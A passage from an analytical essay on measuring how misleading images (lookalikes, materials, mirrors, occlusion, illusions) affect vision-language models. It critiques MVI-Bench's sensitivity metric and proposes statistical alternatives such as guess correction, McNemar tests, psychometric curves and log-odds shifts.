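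All four measures rank the models in the same order. Switching formulas doesn't solve the problem, because all four measure change, and a model with low normal accuracy often has less room to get worse. If Qwen had got only 66 of the 105 normal images right instead of 85, its MVI-Sensitivity would have fallen from 40.0% to 22.7%, even with no improvement on the misleading images.

The measure can still help a developer find the causes of a model's errors. Qwen does well when nothing is in the way, so its 40% relative drop is a good reason to think that occlusion, or something that comes with it, causes many of its errors. Molmo makes many errors even on the normal images, so a developer would have to look for other causes too. But someone choosing between the two models for a task with partly hidden objects should look first at Acc_m, which is the same for both. MVI-Sensitivity alone would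 lead them to choose Molmo, even though Qwen does just as well on the misleading images and much better on the normal ones.

I would always publish Acc_n and Acc_m next to the sensitivity, as Chen and colleagues do for each category, and I would not rank models by sensitivity alone. Their overall columns include Acc_m and MVI-Sensitivity but omit Acc_n, which readers have to calculate.

### Correcting for guesses

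With four options, a model that guesses at random has a 25% chance of being right. This limits how high MVI-Sensitivity can be for a model that guesses when it can't answer. If such a model gets 90% of the normal images right and guesses on all the misleading ones, its MVI-Sensitivity is (90 − 25)/90 = 72%. If it gets only 60% of the normal images right, its MVI-Sensitivity is (60 − 25)/60 = 58%, even though its accuracy on the misleading images has also fallen to chance.

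A simple correction assumes that a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest:

Acc = k + (1 − k) × 25%, so k = (Acc − 25%) / 75%

The relative drop in k, from normal to misleading images, is then

(Acc_n − Acc_m) / (Acc_n − 25%)

For GPT-5 Chat, k falls from 77% to 52%, so the relative drop is 33% with the correction and 23% without it. If the number of options varies, as in VIA-Bench, the tester should replace 25% with the average chance of guessing correctly.

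The correction can change how models rank. On images with misleading materials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an MVI-Sensitivity of 34.4% and SAIL-VL2-2B, a small open model from ByteDance, has 36.9%. The correction raises these to 59.6% for Claude and 55.7% for SAIL-VL2-2B. Claude got fewer of the normal images right (59.2% against 73.8%), so guesses probably made up more of its correct answers.

Sometimes the corrected value exceeds 100%. Molmo's accuracy in the mirror category fell from 80.77% to 21.15%, which gives

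(80.77 − 21.15) / (80.77 − 25) = 107%

Molmo's accuracy of 21.15% is compatible with pure guessing. It got 22 of 104 questions right, while guessing on every question would give 26 correct answers on average, and anything from about 17 to 35 would be unsurprising. The mirrors may have drawn Molmo to the wrong answer so strongly that it would have done better by guessing, but we can't conclude that from this score.

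It is also compatible with a model that never guesses. Molmo might have answered 22 of the questions correctly without guessing and confidently chosen the reflected number of people in the other 82. The correction would then be wrong, because it would subtract lucky guesses that Molmo never made. This is a weakness of the correction for misleading images, which are designed to make a particular wrong answer attractive. The original ratio is more appropriate if the model is confidently wrong, and the corrected ratio is more appropriate if it is guessing. The truth probably lies between the two, so it makes sense to report both.

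The tester can partly tell which is closer by recording which wrong answers the model chooses. If each question has a single distractor that fits the cue, a model that guesses should choose that distractor in about a third of its errors. A much larger share suggests that the cue is influencing the model's answers.

### How much could be luck

A test includes only a sample of the images it could have used, so its accuracy figures have a margin of error. In a category with 105 pairs, an accuracy of around 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 9.5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 55.23% in the occlusion category is therefore compatible with a true accuracy between 46% and 65% on similar images. With all 624 pairs, the margin is about 4 points.

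The differences between the leading models are smaller than that. GPT-5 Chat got 398 of the misleading images right, GPT-4.1 got 392 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 390. All three answered the same questions, so comparing their answers question by question would be more precise than their separate margins of error suggest, but a lead of six or eight questions is still weak evidence that one model is better than another.

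MVI-Sensitivity depends on two accuracies, and small changes in both can add up. Flash got 64 of the normal images and 58 of the misleading ones right in the occlusion category. With three more correct answers on normal images and three fewer on misleading ones, its MVI-Sensitivity would have been

(67 − 55) / 67 = 17.9%

That is nearly double the published 9.4%, and higher than Pro's 15.9%. So Flash's apparent advantage over Pro in this category may be due to luck as well as to the way the ratio works.

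Averaging five runs reduces the variation in a model's replies to the same questions, but it doesn't solve this problem because there are still only 105 pairs. The table also contains 18 × 6 × 2 = 216 category accuracies, and about eleven of these will be outside their 95% margins by chance. Readers notice the best and worst results in a category, which are also the most likely to be partly due to luck.

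### The effect of removing easy pairs

The margins of error don't cover errors caused by how the sample was chosen. For example, Chen and colleagues removed 165 easy pairs, which raises MVI-Sensitivity. The formula divides the drop in correct answers by the number of correct answers on normal images. If a model gets both images in a pair right, the pair adds to the second number but not the first, so removing it raises the result.

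If GPT-5 Chat had answered all the removed pairs correctly, its result on the original collection would have been

(682 − 563) / 682 = 17.4%

The published value of 23.0% is about a third higher. GPT-5 Chat would probably have made a few mistakes on the removed pairs, but they wouldn't change the result much. For example, if it had got all the normal images right and missed ten of the misleading ones, the result would be 18.9%.

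This assumption is unnecessary for the two small models that Chen and colleagues used to find the easy pairs, because both had answered the removed pairs correctly. Adding these pairs back reduces the MVI-Sensitivity of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 45.0% to 33.3% and that of InternVL3-2B from 47.7% to 35.3%. These figures are still slightly uncertain, because the main test may have listed the options in a different order.

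The filter therefore seems to inflate the values of strong and weak models by a similar proportion, so it probably has little effect on their ranking. But it widens the gaps between them. Qwen2.5-VL-3B is 22 percentage points more sensitive than GPT-5 Chat on the published set, but would be about 16 points more sensitive on the original set.

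## Finer measures of sensitivity

Even on an unfiltered set of images, MVI-Sensitivity would depend only on two average accuracies. It can't show which answers changed, how strong a cue has to be to change them, or how close the model came to changing the rest. To find these out, a tester needs, respectively, the outcome for each pair, images with cues of different strengths, and the probabilities the model gives to its possible answers.

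### Four outcomes for each pair

In each pair, a model can be right on both images, only on the normal image, only on the misleading image, or on neither. If a, b, c and d are the numbers of pairs with these outcomes and n is their total, then

Acc_n = (a + b) / n and Acc_m = (a + c) / n

MVI-Sensitivity = |Acc_n − Acc_m| / Acc_n = |b − c| / (a + b)

A pair that the model gets right only on the misleading image therefore cancels out a pair that it gets right only on the normal image. The table shows how much this cancellation can hide. Its two models are invented, but their accuracies match those of Gemini 2.5 Flash in the occlusion category of MVI-Bench, where it got 64 of 105 normal images and 58 misleading ones right.

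| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both images (a) | 58 | 38 |
| Right only on the normal image (b) | 6 | 26 |
| Right only on the misleading image (c) | 0 | 20 |
| Right on neither (d) | 41 | 21 |
| MVI-Sensitivity, \|b − c\| / (a + b) | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Correct answers lost, b / (a + b) | 9.4% | 40.6% |
| Pair accuracy, a / n | 55.2% | 36.2% |

Flash could resemble either of them. Its published accuracies are consistent with it answering correctly on both images in anywhere from 17 to 58 pairs, so it may have lost between 9% and 73% of its correct answers.

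If a model's answers to the two images were unrelated, we would expect it to get 64 × 58 / 105 ≈ 35 pairs completely right. The erratic model gets 38, so knowing that it was right about a normal image hardly helps predict whether it will be right about the misleading one, whereas for the steady model it helps a lot.

The difference is probably smaller on MVI-Bench as a whole than in this example. Chen and colleagues report that about 4% of pairs were answered correctly only on the misleading image. If that holds for GPT-5 Chat, c is about 25 and b about 144, so the model lost 28% of its correct answers, compared with an MVI-Sensitivity of 23%. But 4% is an overall figure, and the rate for a single model or category could be much higher. Random guessing on about a fifth of the pairs would be enough to produce the 4%.

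### Testing whether the drop is real

McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether b and c differ by more than chance. It uses only the pairs in which the model is right on exactly one image. If the cue made no difference overall, each of these pairs would be equally likely to count towards b or c, like a coin toss. For the steady model, all six go to b. The probability of a result this lopsided in either direction is

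2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3.1%

For larger numbers, one can use the approximation

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The erratic model's value is (6 − 1)² / 46 = 0.54, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 46% of the time. So the evidence for a net harmful effect is stronger for the steady model, even though the erratic model lost more than four times as many correct answers.

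McNemar's test measures whether changes go mostly in one direction, not how many there are. The erratic model may have changed many of its answers for reasons unrelated to the cue. A tester can check this by showing it the normal images again with the options in a different order. If reordering alone makes it lose about 20 of its 64 correct answers, the cue probably explains few of the 26 losses.

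We can sometimes apply the test to the full benchmark without knowing the pair outcomes. GPT-5 Chat got 517 normal and 398 misleading images right. Of the pair outcomes that fit these totals, b = 226 and c = 107 give the weakest evidence of a drop, with a χ² of about 42. Chance would produce a χ² this large less than once in a billion times, so the drop is real whatever the pair outcomes were, although the test can't show whether the cues or other differences between the images caused it.

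The same test can compare two models on the same images. GPT-5 Chat got six more misleading images right than GPT-4.1. If, for example, GPT-5 Chat alone was right on 33 images and GPT-4.1 alone on 27, a lead at least this large for either model would occur by chance about half the time.

Some benchmarks already score related answers together. HallusionBench, a test of hallucinations and visual illusions, has a score for groups of questions about the same image. NaturalBench groups two images with two questions, and its strictest score counts only groups with all four answers right. Sun and colleagues sort pairs of opposite questions about one image in a similar way. GPT-5 gave opposite answers, as it should, to 92.3% of these pairs, but both answers were right in only 61.2% and both were wrong in 31.1%. Most of its failures were consistent misjudgments, but a tester who saw only a simple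 average might have mistaken them for confusion about the wording.

Pair outcomes require no extra queries. The tester only has to record which images belong together, information that the public copy of MVI-Bench's data lacks. But pair outcomes reduce every answer to right or wrong. If a model is barely right about the normal image and barely wrong about the misleading one, the pair counts as a loss, while a drop from near certainty to a narrow preference for the right answer counts as no effect. Pairs that the model gets wrong on both images can also hide an effect of the cue, for example if the model switches from a random wrong option to the distractor.

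### Images of graded strength

A matched pair has only two settings, with the cue and without it. Psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, uses a series of images instead. The experimenter gradually changes the strength of the cue or the size of the true difference and fits a psychometric curve to the answers. A common choice is the logistic curve

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − μ) / s))

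where x is the strength and P(x) the probability of a particular answer. At x = μ, the point of subjective equality, the observer chooses each of two answers half the time. The smaller s is, the more steeply the curve rises. *Artificial mental phenomena* (2019), which proposes this approach for finding perceptual biases in AI models, relates a steeper slope to a smaller just noticeable difference, the smallest difference that an observer can reliably detect.

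Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, fitted such curves to VLMs' answers on simple comparisons. In one task, the model had to say whether the upper or lower of two circles was larger. Qwen 2.5 7B's point of subjective equality was +0.080 on the study's scale of size differences, so the lower circle had to be noticeably larger before the model chose it half the time. According to the fitted curve, the model would choose the lower of two equal circles only about 12.5% of the time.

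These images contained no illusion, so a shifted curve alone is not evidence of one. A tester also needs a curve for control images. The following numbers are invented to show how this would work for the Müller-Lyer illusion. The model must answer "top" or "bottom" when asked which line is longer. The fins fold back on the bottom line and spread outwards on the top one, so the illusion favours "top". The table shows how often the model answers "bottom".

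| Bottom line longer by | 0% | 4% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without fins | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| With fins | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

Without fins, the point of subjective equality is 4%, because this model has a slight preference for "top". With fins, it is 12%, so the fins shift the model's judgment by 8% of the line's length. Watanabe's measure D shows whether a model's answers follow the fins, while this shift shows how large a real difference the fins can outweigh.

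Testing at a single strength would not be enough. Another model's curve with fins could have its midpoint at 9% and be much steeper, with s = 1 instead of 4. At a true difference of 8%, both models would answer "bottom" 27% of the time, so they would seem equally accurate in a test with only that difference. At 12%, the steeper model would be right 95% of the time and the first model only 50%.

The question has no "same" option because a model could choose it from memory at every strength. At 0%, neither answer is correct, so the tester should use those images only to fit the curve, not to calculate accuracy.

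### What graded illusions have shown

*Quantifying Semantic Priors vs Visual Evidence in Visual Language Models via Psychometric Curve Analysis* uses this method to test VLMs on illusions. Its dataset, IlluQuant, separately varies how closely an image resembles a familiar template and how strong the visual evidence is. Stronger resemblance made errors from prior knowledge much more likely, and the evidence had to be several times as strong to offset even part of this effect. The separate scales let researchers express one in terms of the other, for example as the extra difference in length needed to make up for longer fins.

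Sun and colleagues also made their altered illusions at ten strengths, but they report accuracy at each strength instead of a point of subjective equality. GPT-5 got only 0–5% of the altered illusions right at any strength, which fits their view that it was recalling the original figure. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy rose from 22% to 40%, so it seems to have made some use of the changes in the image.

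Sun and colleagues' results for the control images are harder to interpret. As the strength increased, accuracy without the inducers fell from 70% to 25% for GPT-5 and from 70% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.1. If a greater strength means a larger real difference, the comparison should have become easier. They also say the gap between GPT-5's two curves is constant at about 62 percentage points, which can't be right if one curve falls by 45 points and the other stays between 0% and 5%. The flat curve is still good evidence that GPT-5 ignored the altered part of the figure, but the size of the gap is poor evidence of how much memory contributed.

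To separate memory from general difficulty, they also calculate an "illusion multiplier", R. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

R = |drop from original to altered illusions| / |drop from original to altered controls|

For GPT-5, the drops are 87.3 and 44.3 points, so R = 1.97. But a low R doesn't mean that a model is robust. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has an R of 0.13 because its accuracy fell from 22% to 14% on the illusions and from 74% to 11% on the controls. It had little accuracy to lose on the illusions, and its large drop on the controls made the ratio even smaller.

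### Grading cues in photographs

For some misleading images, the scale is easy to choose. A tester can cover 10%, 20% or 30% of an object, or show more or less of a mirror's frame. Resemblance is harder to scale because there is no physical quantity a tester can vary to make a stool look more like a mushroom. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) suggests a solution. Its images blend a duck and a rabbit in different proportions, and the point of subjective equality is the mixture at which "rabbit" has a probability of 50%. The paper compared people with image classifiers, but the same images would work with a VLM. Blends with no clear correct answer are useful for finding the midpoint, but a tester would have to drop them before calculating accuracy.

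Questions about whether something is there at all need a slightly different curve. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses

P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c / α)^β)

where c is the contrast of a pattern and P(c) is how often the model says that it can see one. The curve reaches 50% at c = α × (ln 2)^(1/β). The study fits a separate curve for every wording of the question, so that a change in the threshold between wordings becomes visible. This is a sensible precaution for misleading images too, since a model's willingness to say "yes" can look like good eyesight.

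Testing with graded images takes many queries. With six strengths and 100 images at each, measuring one curve with the cue and one without it takes 1,200 queries for a single kind of cue and a single wording, nearly as many as the whole of MVI-Bench. Repeating one image 100 times can't replace using 100 different images if the model always gives the same answer. Kumaran and colleagues therefore made many images at each strength and varied details that shouldn't matter, such as positions and visual noise.

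A curve also applies only to the scale the tester chose. A model might need 8% more length to overcome the fins and 30% more of a mirror's frame to notice a reflection, but these figures can't show which cue misleads it more because they are on different scales. If the curve is flat, as GPT-5's was, there may be no point of subjective equality, and software that reports one anyway is extrapolating. It is best to publish the share of answers at each strength along with the fitted curve.

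### The Visual Sensitivity Index

A model's output probabilities can reveal changes that its answers don't. Genpei Zhang uses them in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, a preprint, to calculate the Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) for a single question:

1. A program takes the main noun phrase from the question, such as "spoon" from "Is there a spoon in the image?"
2. An object detector, Grounding-DINO, looks for that object and draws a box around it. Another model, SAM, narrows the box to the object's outline.
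3. The program blurs that region and leaves the rest of the image alone.
4. The VLM receives the question with the original image and again with the blurred one, and the program records its probabilities for the next token.

If P_i is the probability of token i with the original image and Q_i its probability with the blurred one, then

VSI = Σ_i P_i ln(P_i / Q_i)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Zhang calls a sample insensitive if its VSI is below 0.05. For example, if blurring lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 80% and raises that of "no" from 10% to 20%, then

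VSI = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.2) = 0.037

This sample would count as insensitive even though the chance of "no" has doubled. The VSI can also be low when the answer changes. For example, it is only 0.020 if "yes" falls from 55% to 45%.

Zhang tested six open VLMs on three benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, 40–97% of the samples were insensitive. Blurring the whole image instead reduced the insensitive share for Qwen3-VL-8B from about 42% to 6% in a set of 200 samples. The model evidently used the images, but often gave nearly the same probabilities without a clear view of the region that the question seemed to be about.

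This doesn't necessarily mean the model ignored relevant evidence. A blurred dog may still be recognisable, and a collar or lead outside the blurred region may also identify it. The detector may also have chosen the wrong region. POPE, one of the three benchmarks, asks whether an object is in an image, and usually half of the objects are absent. The detector found a region for more than 97% of the questions. If Zhang's sample had the usual balance, the detector must often have marked something else when the object was absent, and a model that kept answering "no" after the program blurred that irrelevant region was correct.

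Different models tended to be insensitive on the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang suggests that similar training led them to ignore the same things. Badly chosen blur regions could also explain part of this correlation. The blurred region depended only on the question and the image, so a bad choice would have made all six models look insensitive.

### What the vision encoders registered

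Zhang then checked whether the blur was detectable in the output of each model's vision encoder. He trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the encoder's features to distinguish original images from blurred ones. The test used 83 images on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive. Across the six models' encoders, the probe was right 72–79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' most likely token changed on only two to nine of the 83 images (2–11%).

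The encoders therefore registered the blur in many images where the answer stayed the same. Zhang concludes that the information reached the encoder but had no effect on the output. He measures this gap by subtracting the share of changed answers from the probe's accuracy, which gives 0.66–0.71. This difference has no clear meaning, because if the encoder registered nothing and the model never changed its answer, the probe would still be right half the time by chance and the gap would be 0.50.

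More importantly, the probe detects blur, not the information needed to answer the question. An encoder's features can show that a dog is blurred while still showing that it is a dog, in which case the model's answer should stay the same. To show that a model ignored useful evidence, a tester would have to train the probe to read out the correct answer, for example to tell stools from mushrooms, and then find images where the probe is right and the model is wrong. Similarly, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, test whether visual information is available by trying to reconstruct the image, and separately measure how far the model follows what the image shows.

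### Why insensitivity to blur is not robustness

A low VSI means only that blurring part of one image hardly changed the model's answer, which may already have been wrong. Despite the similar names, it doesn't mean the same as a low MVI-Sensitivity.

Heavily blurring the image of stools that look like mushrooms, for example, removes the legs and other details that identify them as stools, but may preserve the rounded outline that makes them look like mushrooms. A model that relied on the outline would confidently answer "mushrooms" for both the original and blurred images and have a VSI near zero. A model that used the legs might answer "stools" for the original image and "mushrooms" for the blurred one. Its VSI would be high because it had used the right evidence.

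Blurring can also miss the decisive part of a misleading image. If the question is "How many people are in the room?" and the room has a mirror, the program would blur the people and perhaps their reflections, but leave intact the mirror's frame, which shows that some of the people are reflections.

The relationship between VSI and errors varies even on ordinary benchmarks. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B had an error rate of 10.5% on the fifth of samples with the lowest VSI and made no errors on the fifth with the highest. On MMVP, a test of visual details, its error rate rose from 15% in the lowest fifth to 25% in the highest, so it did worse where it was more sensitive. A model's confidence, the probability of its most likely answer, was the best predictor of errors in ten of Zhang's 18 combinations of model and benchmark. VSI alone was best in one, though it contributed to the best combined measure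 in seven others.

The calculation is quick, taking 0.7–1.1 seconds per question for the models with about seven billion parameters and 2.3 seconds for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The greater obstacle is that it requires the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens, which many providers of closed models don't supply.

With access to these probabilities, there is a more direct way to measure the effect of a misleading image. The tester can compare the odds of the correct answer over the distractor within a matched pair:

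shift = ln(p_correct / p_distractor) on the normal image − ln(p_correct / p_distractor) on the misleading image

Suppose a model gives "stools" 90% and "mushrooms" 2% for the normal image, but 50% and 40% for the misleading one. The pair counts as a success because the model is right both times. But the odds have fallen from 45 to 1.25, a shift of 3.6 in natural log odds, and a slightly stronger cue would probably have changed the answer. Unlike the VSI, this measure is signed, and a negative shift means that the misleading image made the correct answer more likely relative to the distractor.

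Kumaran and colleagues provide some support for using probabilities in this way. They found that in simple visual comparisons, the difference between a model's scores for two answers closely followed the strength of the evidence. When they held the difficulty constant, the model was also right more often when the difference was larger. On complex visual reasoning, the difference still helped to predict whether a model was right, but it no longer showed the full pattern expected of a measure of evidence. So for photographs, the shift is more useful for finding pairs to examine closely than for measuring precisely how strong a cue is. It is also unsuitable for models that write intermediate reasoning, unless the tester measures the probabilities after the reasoning ends.

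### Choosing a measure and publishing the data

For choosing between models, pair accuracy is a good complement to Acc_m because it also counts mistakes on the normal images. A developer who wants to know how often a cue destroys a correct answer needs b / (a + b) and a second run on the normal images for comparison. Only graded images can show how much of an object can be hidden before a system fails. The shift in odds is most useful during development, when it can show that a new version of a model is getting closer to an error, even if its answers are still correct. The VSI tests only whether the answer depends on a particular region, and a person has to check that the program has blurred the right one.

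Most of these choices can wait until after the test if the tester keeps the data for every item. A useful release would include:

- the image, its source, and whether someone edited it
- a pair number, and the strength of the cue if it varies
- the exact question and the order of the options in each query
- the correct answer and the option that fits the cue
- the model's version and settings
- the full reply, the answer extracted from it, and a mark for missing or unreadable replies
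- the probability of each option, where the provider supplies it

Watanabe's study is a good example of how to share data. He released his images, prompts and code along with all 478,880 responses, including those from the pilot and a preliminary check. Others can use them to calculate measures he didn't use, or generate new images with the same program. A similar release for MVI-Bench would let readers calculate the exact share of answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash lost, instead of a range of 9–73%.

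## What the tests show for concepts, attributes and relationships

On MVI-Bench's misleading images, models did best with objects that look like something else and worst with mirrors and partly hidden objects. People got at least 97% of the misleading images right in every category.

The table shows six of the 18 models that Chen and colleagues tested. Each cell gives the accuracy on normal images, then on misleading images, with the relative drop (MVI-Sensitivity) in brackets.

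| Model | Concepts | Attributes | Relationships | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 84 → 70 (16%) | 84 → 59 (30%) | 82 → 61 (25%) | 83 → 64 (23%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 → 74 (12%) | 66 → 53 (19%) | 81 → 58 (28%) | 79 → 63 (21%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 → 66 (22%) | 79 → 64 (19%) | 85 → 60 (30%) | 84 → 63 (26%) |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 86 → 73 (15%) | 84 → 51 (39%) | 84 → 50 (40%) | 85 → 58 (32%) |
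| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 → 49 (40%) | 59 → 39 (34%) | 72 → 39 (46%) | 73 → 42 (42%) |
| Molmo-7B | 76 → 36 (52%) | 65 → 35 (46%) | 74 → 39 (47%) | 73 → 38 (49%) |

These figures come from adding up the correct answers in the published category results, which is why Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall drop is 26% and not the published 22%. The published accuracies on materials for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also need a correction, because they fit the models' overall accuracies only if they are numbers of correct answers out of 103. For example, GPT-4o's 58.00% and 43.00% become 56.3% and 41.7%. The correction doesn't change the three models' relative drops.

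GPT-5 Chat, from August 2025, is the newest closed model in the comparison, and none of the 18 models is from 2026. Several of the more specialised tests below include newer models, but those tests use their own images and questions.

The next table averages the results of all 18 models in each category.

| Category | Acc_n | Acc_m | Average relative drop | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
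| Visual resemblance | 89% | 62% | 30% | 15% (GPT-4.1) | 52% (InternVL3-2B) |
| Representation confusion | 77% | 58% | 26% | 8% (GPT-4.1) | 67% (Molmo-7B) |
| Material confusion | 73% | 48% | 34% | 19% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 46% (Molmo-7B) |
| Mirror reflection | 86% | 41% | 52% | 18% (GPT-5 Chat) | 74% (LLaVA-OneVision-7B) |
| Occlusion confusion | 69% | 42% | 38% | 9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 59% (Qwen2.5-VL-32B) |
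| Visual illusion | 85% | 52% | 39% | 28% (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) | 51% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) |

### Lookalikes and pictures of things

In the resemblance category, which includes the stools that look like mushrooms, Qwen2-VL-72B got the most misleading images right (80 of 105). GPT-4.1 narrowly had the smallest relative drop, from 91 correct answers to 77, compared with 95 to 80 for Qwen2-VL-72B and 88 to 74 for GPT-5 Chat. One or two different answers would have changed that order, so the three models are better described as about equal.

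InternVL3-2B did worst, with 88 correct answers on normal images and 42 on misleading ones. However, it was one of the two models that Chen and colleagues used to find and remove easy pairs, so its result is probably too low. Among the other models, SAIL-VL2-2B had the largest drop, at 42%.

The models differed more on pictures of things. GPT-4.1 got 87 of 107 normal images right and 80 of the misleading ones. That net loss of seven could be luck, depending on how many answers changed from wrong to right. Molmo-7B fell from 75 to 25, about as many as it would get by guessing. No other model lost more than 40% of its normal accuracy in this category, so Molmo's failure is weak evidence about VLMs in general.

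A test by Zhao and colleagues, using a photograph of a van with a painted convertible, suggests that such pictures can still mislead much newer models. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, all from 2026, whether the scene contained a real grey convertible. They report that even the most advanced models struggled to answer correctly, although details in the photograph show that the convertible isn't real.

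This is a single image, chosen to illustrate a difficulty, so we can't infer from it how often these models make the mistake. It may also be harder than most images in its category. A truck on a billboard has a frame around it and hangs above the road, but the convertible is painted on a real vehicle, where one might expect to see a car.

### Are materials harder than concepts?

Chen and colleagues conclude that models master visual concepts better than visual attributes. In the material category, the models got fewer misleading images right than in either concept category, but they also got fewer normal images right.

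Chen and colleagues give GPT-4o as one example of a model that misleading materials harmed, but it made 45 errors on the 103 normal images and 60 on the misleading ones, so its poor result mostly reflects trouble with materials in general. GPT-5 Chat and Qwen2-VL-72B are better examples. Both got 87 of the normal images right, but GPT-5 Chat got only 61 of the misleading ones right and Qwen2-VL-72B only 53.

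Whether misleading cues do more harm in questions about materials depends on how we measure the harm:

| Average over 18 models | Resemblance | Representation | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in percentage points | 26.8 | 19.9 | 24.5 |
| Relative drop | 30% | 26% | 34% |
| Relative drop, corrected for guessing | 42% | 38% | 51% |

The models' accuracy fell by slightly more percentage points on resemblance than on materials. Relative to their starting accuracy, however, they lost more on materials because they started lower there. Correcting for guessing widens this relative gap.

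The relative drop was larger for materials than for resemblance in 12 of the 18 models and smaller in the other six. Averaging over the models doesn't remove the effect of which images happened to be chosen, because every model answered the same 103 pairs about materials. The difference of four percentage points between the two average drops could easily disappear with a different set of table tops and fabrics. The results are good evidence that these models were worse at judging materials than at recognising objects, but weak evidence that they were easier to mislead about materials.

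Other studies also found that older models had trouble with materials. According to *FMMC* (2026), a paper on classifying materials, CLIP identified 38% and GPT-4V 43% of the materials in a test with 21 classes. Both models did better than random guessing, which would give about 5%, but the paper describes these results as a significant drop from their accuracy in classifying objects.

*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports better results for realistic 3D scenes. The best model was almost as good as people at recognising a material, even when both the object and its surroundings changed. Yet the models did far worse than people at matching identical flat textures on different shapes and backgrounds, which people find trivial. Some errors came from confusing the texture with the background or with the outline of the shape. The paper suggests that models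 see many photographs of real materials in training but few abstract patterns. If so, we can't predict how hard an image will be for a model from how hard it is for people.

*AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It uses computer-rendered objects in 135 materials, ten shapes and six kinds of lighting. In the simplest of its five tasks, the model sees a reference object and two candidates, and must choose the candidate made of the same material. The candidates differ from the reference in either shape or lighting. This can be misleading because a glossy surface may look dull in soft light.

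The table compares people with Qwen3.8-27B, the best of the 12 open models on this task. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Overall | Different lighting | Different shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.2% | 77.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.0% | 79.9% | 74.1% |

The model was slightly better than people when the lighting changed and clearly worse when the shape changed. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues point out that the artificial shapes, such as spheres with ridges or bumps, may explain part of this difference. A change of shape might affect the model less in photographs of ordinary objects.

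In another task, models had to decide without a reference whether two objects were made of the same material. Several did better than people, who got 63.3% right. But Qwen3.8-27B's answers were sometimes inconsistent. Of the pairs whose material properties really differed and that it had judged to differ in both gloss and metallic look, it still called 39.5% the same material, compared with 14% for people.

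This near-parity doesn't hold in MVI-Bench, where people got 97% of the misleading materials right and the best model got 64%. One reason is that matching rendered surfaces is hard for people too, whereas the answer in MVI-Bench can depend on a detail that gives away the material, such as a peeling corner on a plastic table top.

Newer models are probably another reason. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which was included in both tests, got 60.9% right in the matching task, 16 percentage points less than Qwen3.8-27B. The newer model is slightly smaller, so size can't explain its lead. At least some of this improvement probably carries over to misleading photographs, so MVI-Bench's results for materials may well underestimate current models.

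### Mirrors

Mirrors caused by far the largest average drop in accuracy on MVI-Bench. The models answered 86% of the questions correctly on the normal images, so the questions themselves were evidently not hard. On the misleading images they answered 41% correctly, and Molmo-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered fewer than a quarter correctly.

But the relative drop varied widely between models, averaging 60% for the 12 open ones and 36% for the six closed ones. GPT-5 Chat went from 89 correct answers out of 104 to 73, a drop of 18%, and GPT-4.1 lost 22%. All three OpenAI models lost more on visual illusions than on mirrors. A developer should therefore measure how much reflections affect the particular model in question.

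In *When Depth Lies*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked more demanding questions about reflections. Their test, MIRA-Bench, contains 1,011 images of 525 real scenes with mirrors, glass, water and other reflective surfaces. Some questions are about whether an object is visible directly, in a reflection, or both. Others are about where a reflected object really is or how the camera should move to reach it. Many of the 14,140 questions differ only in how they point out the object, for example with a box or a short description.

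Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.1%, the highest of ten models, and GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%. People scored 85.0% from the photographs alone, and random guessing would give 14.1%.

These scores don't contradict GPT-5 Chat's 70% on MVI-Bench's mirror images, because they come from much stricter marking. To locate a reflected object, a model may have to give its position relative to another object in three ways: left, right or aligned; above, below or aligned; and in front, behind or at the same depth. It gets credit only if all three answers are right, which has a 1 in 27 chance of happening by guessing. For questions about whether an object is reflected, it must get three related yes/no answers right.

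Mirrors may not cause all the errors. A model that is bad at working out positions would also do badly in rooms without mirrors, and MIRA-Bench has no mirror-free versions of its scenes for comparison.

The most informative result concerns extra help. In the main test, every model received an outline of each reflective surface and a depth map, which shows the measured distance to each point. Yin and colleagues then tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with and without these aids:

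| Input | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 30.3% | 52.6% |
| With mirror outlines | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| With depth map | 29.6% | 36.0% |
| With both | 30.4% | 38.3% |

The mirror outlines hardly improved this model's overall accuracy, so finding the mirrors wasn't its main difficulty. It still had to work out what the reflections showed about the room. The depth map made its answers about collisions considerably worse. A depth sensor measures along the path of the light to the mirror and on to the reflected object, so the map can show open space where there is a solid mirror. People did better with the depth map (90.7%), presumably because they knew when not to trust it.

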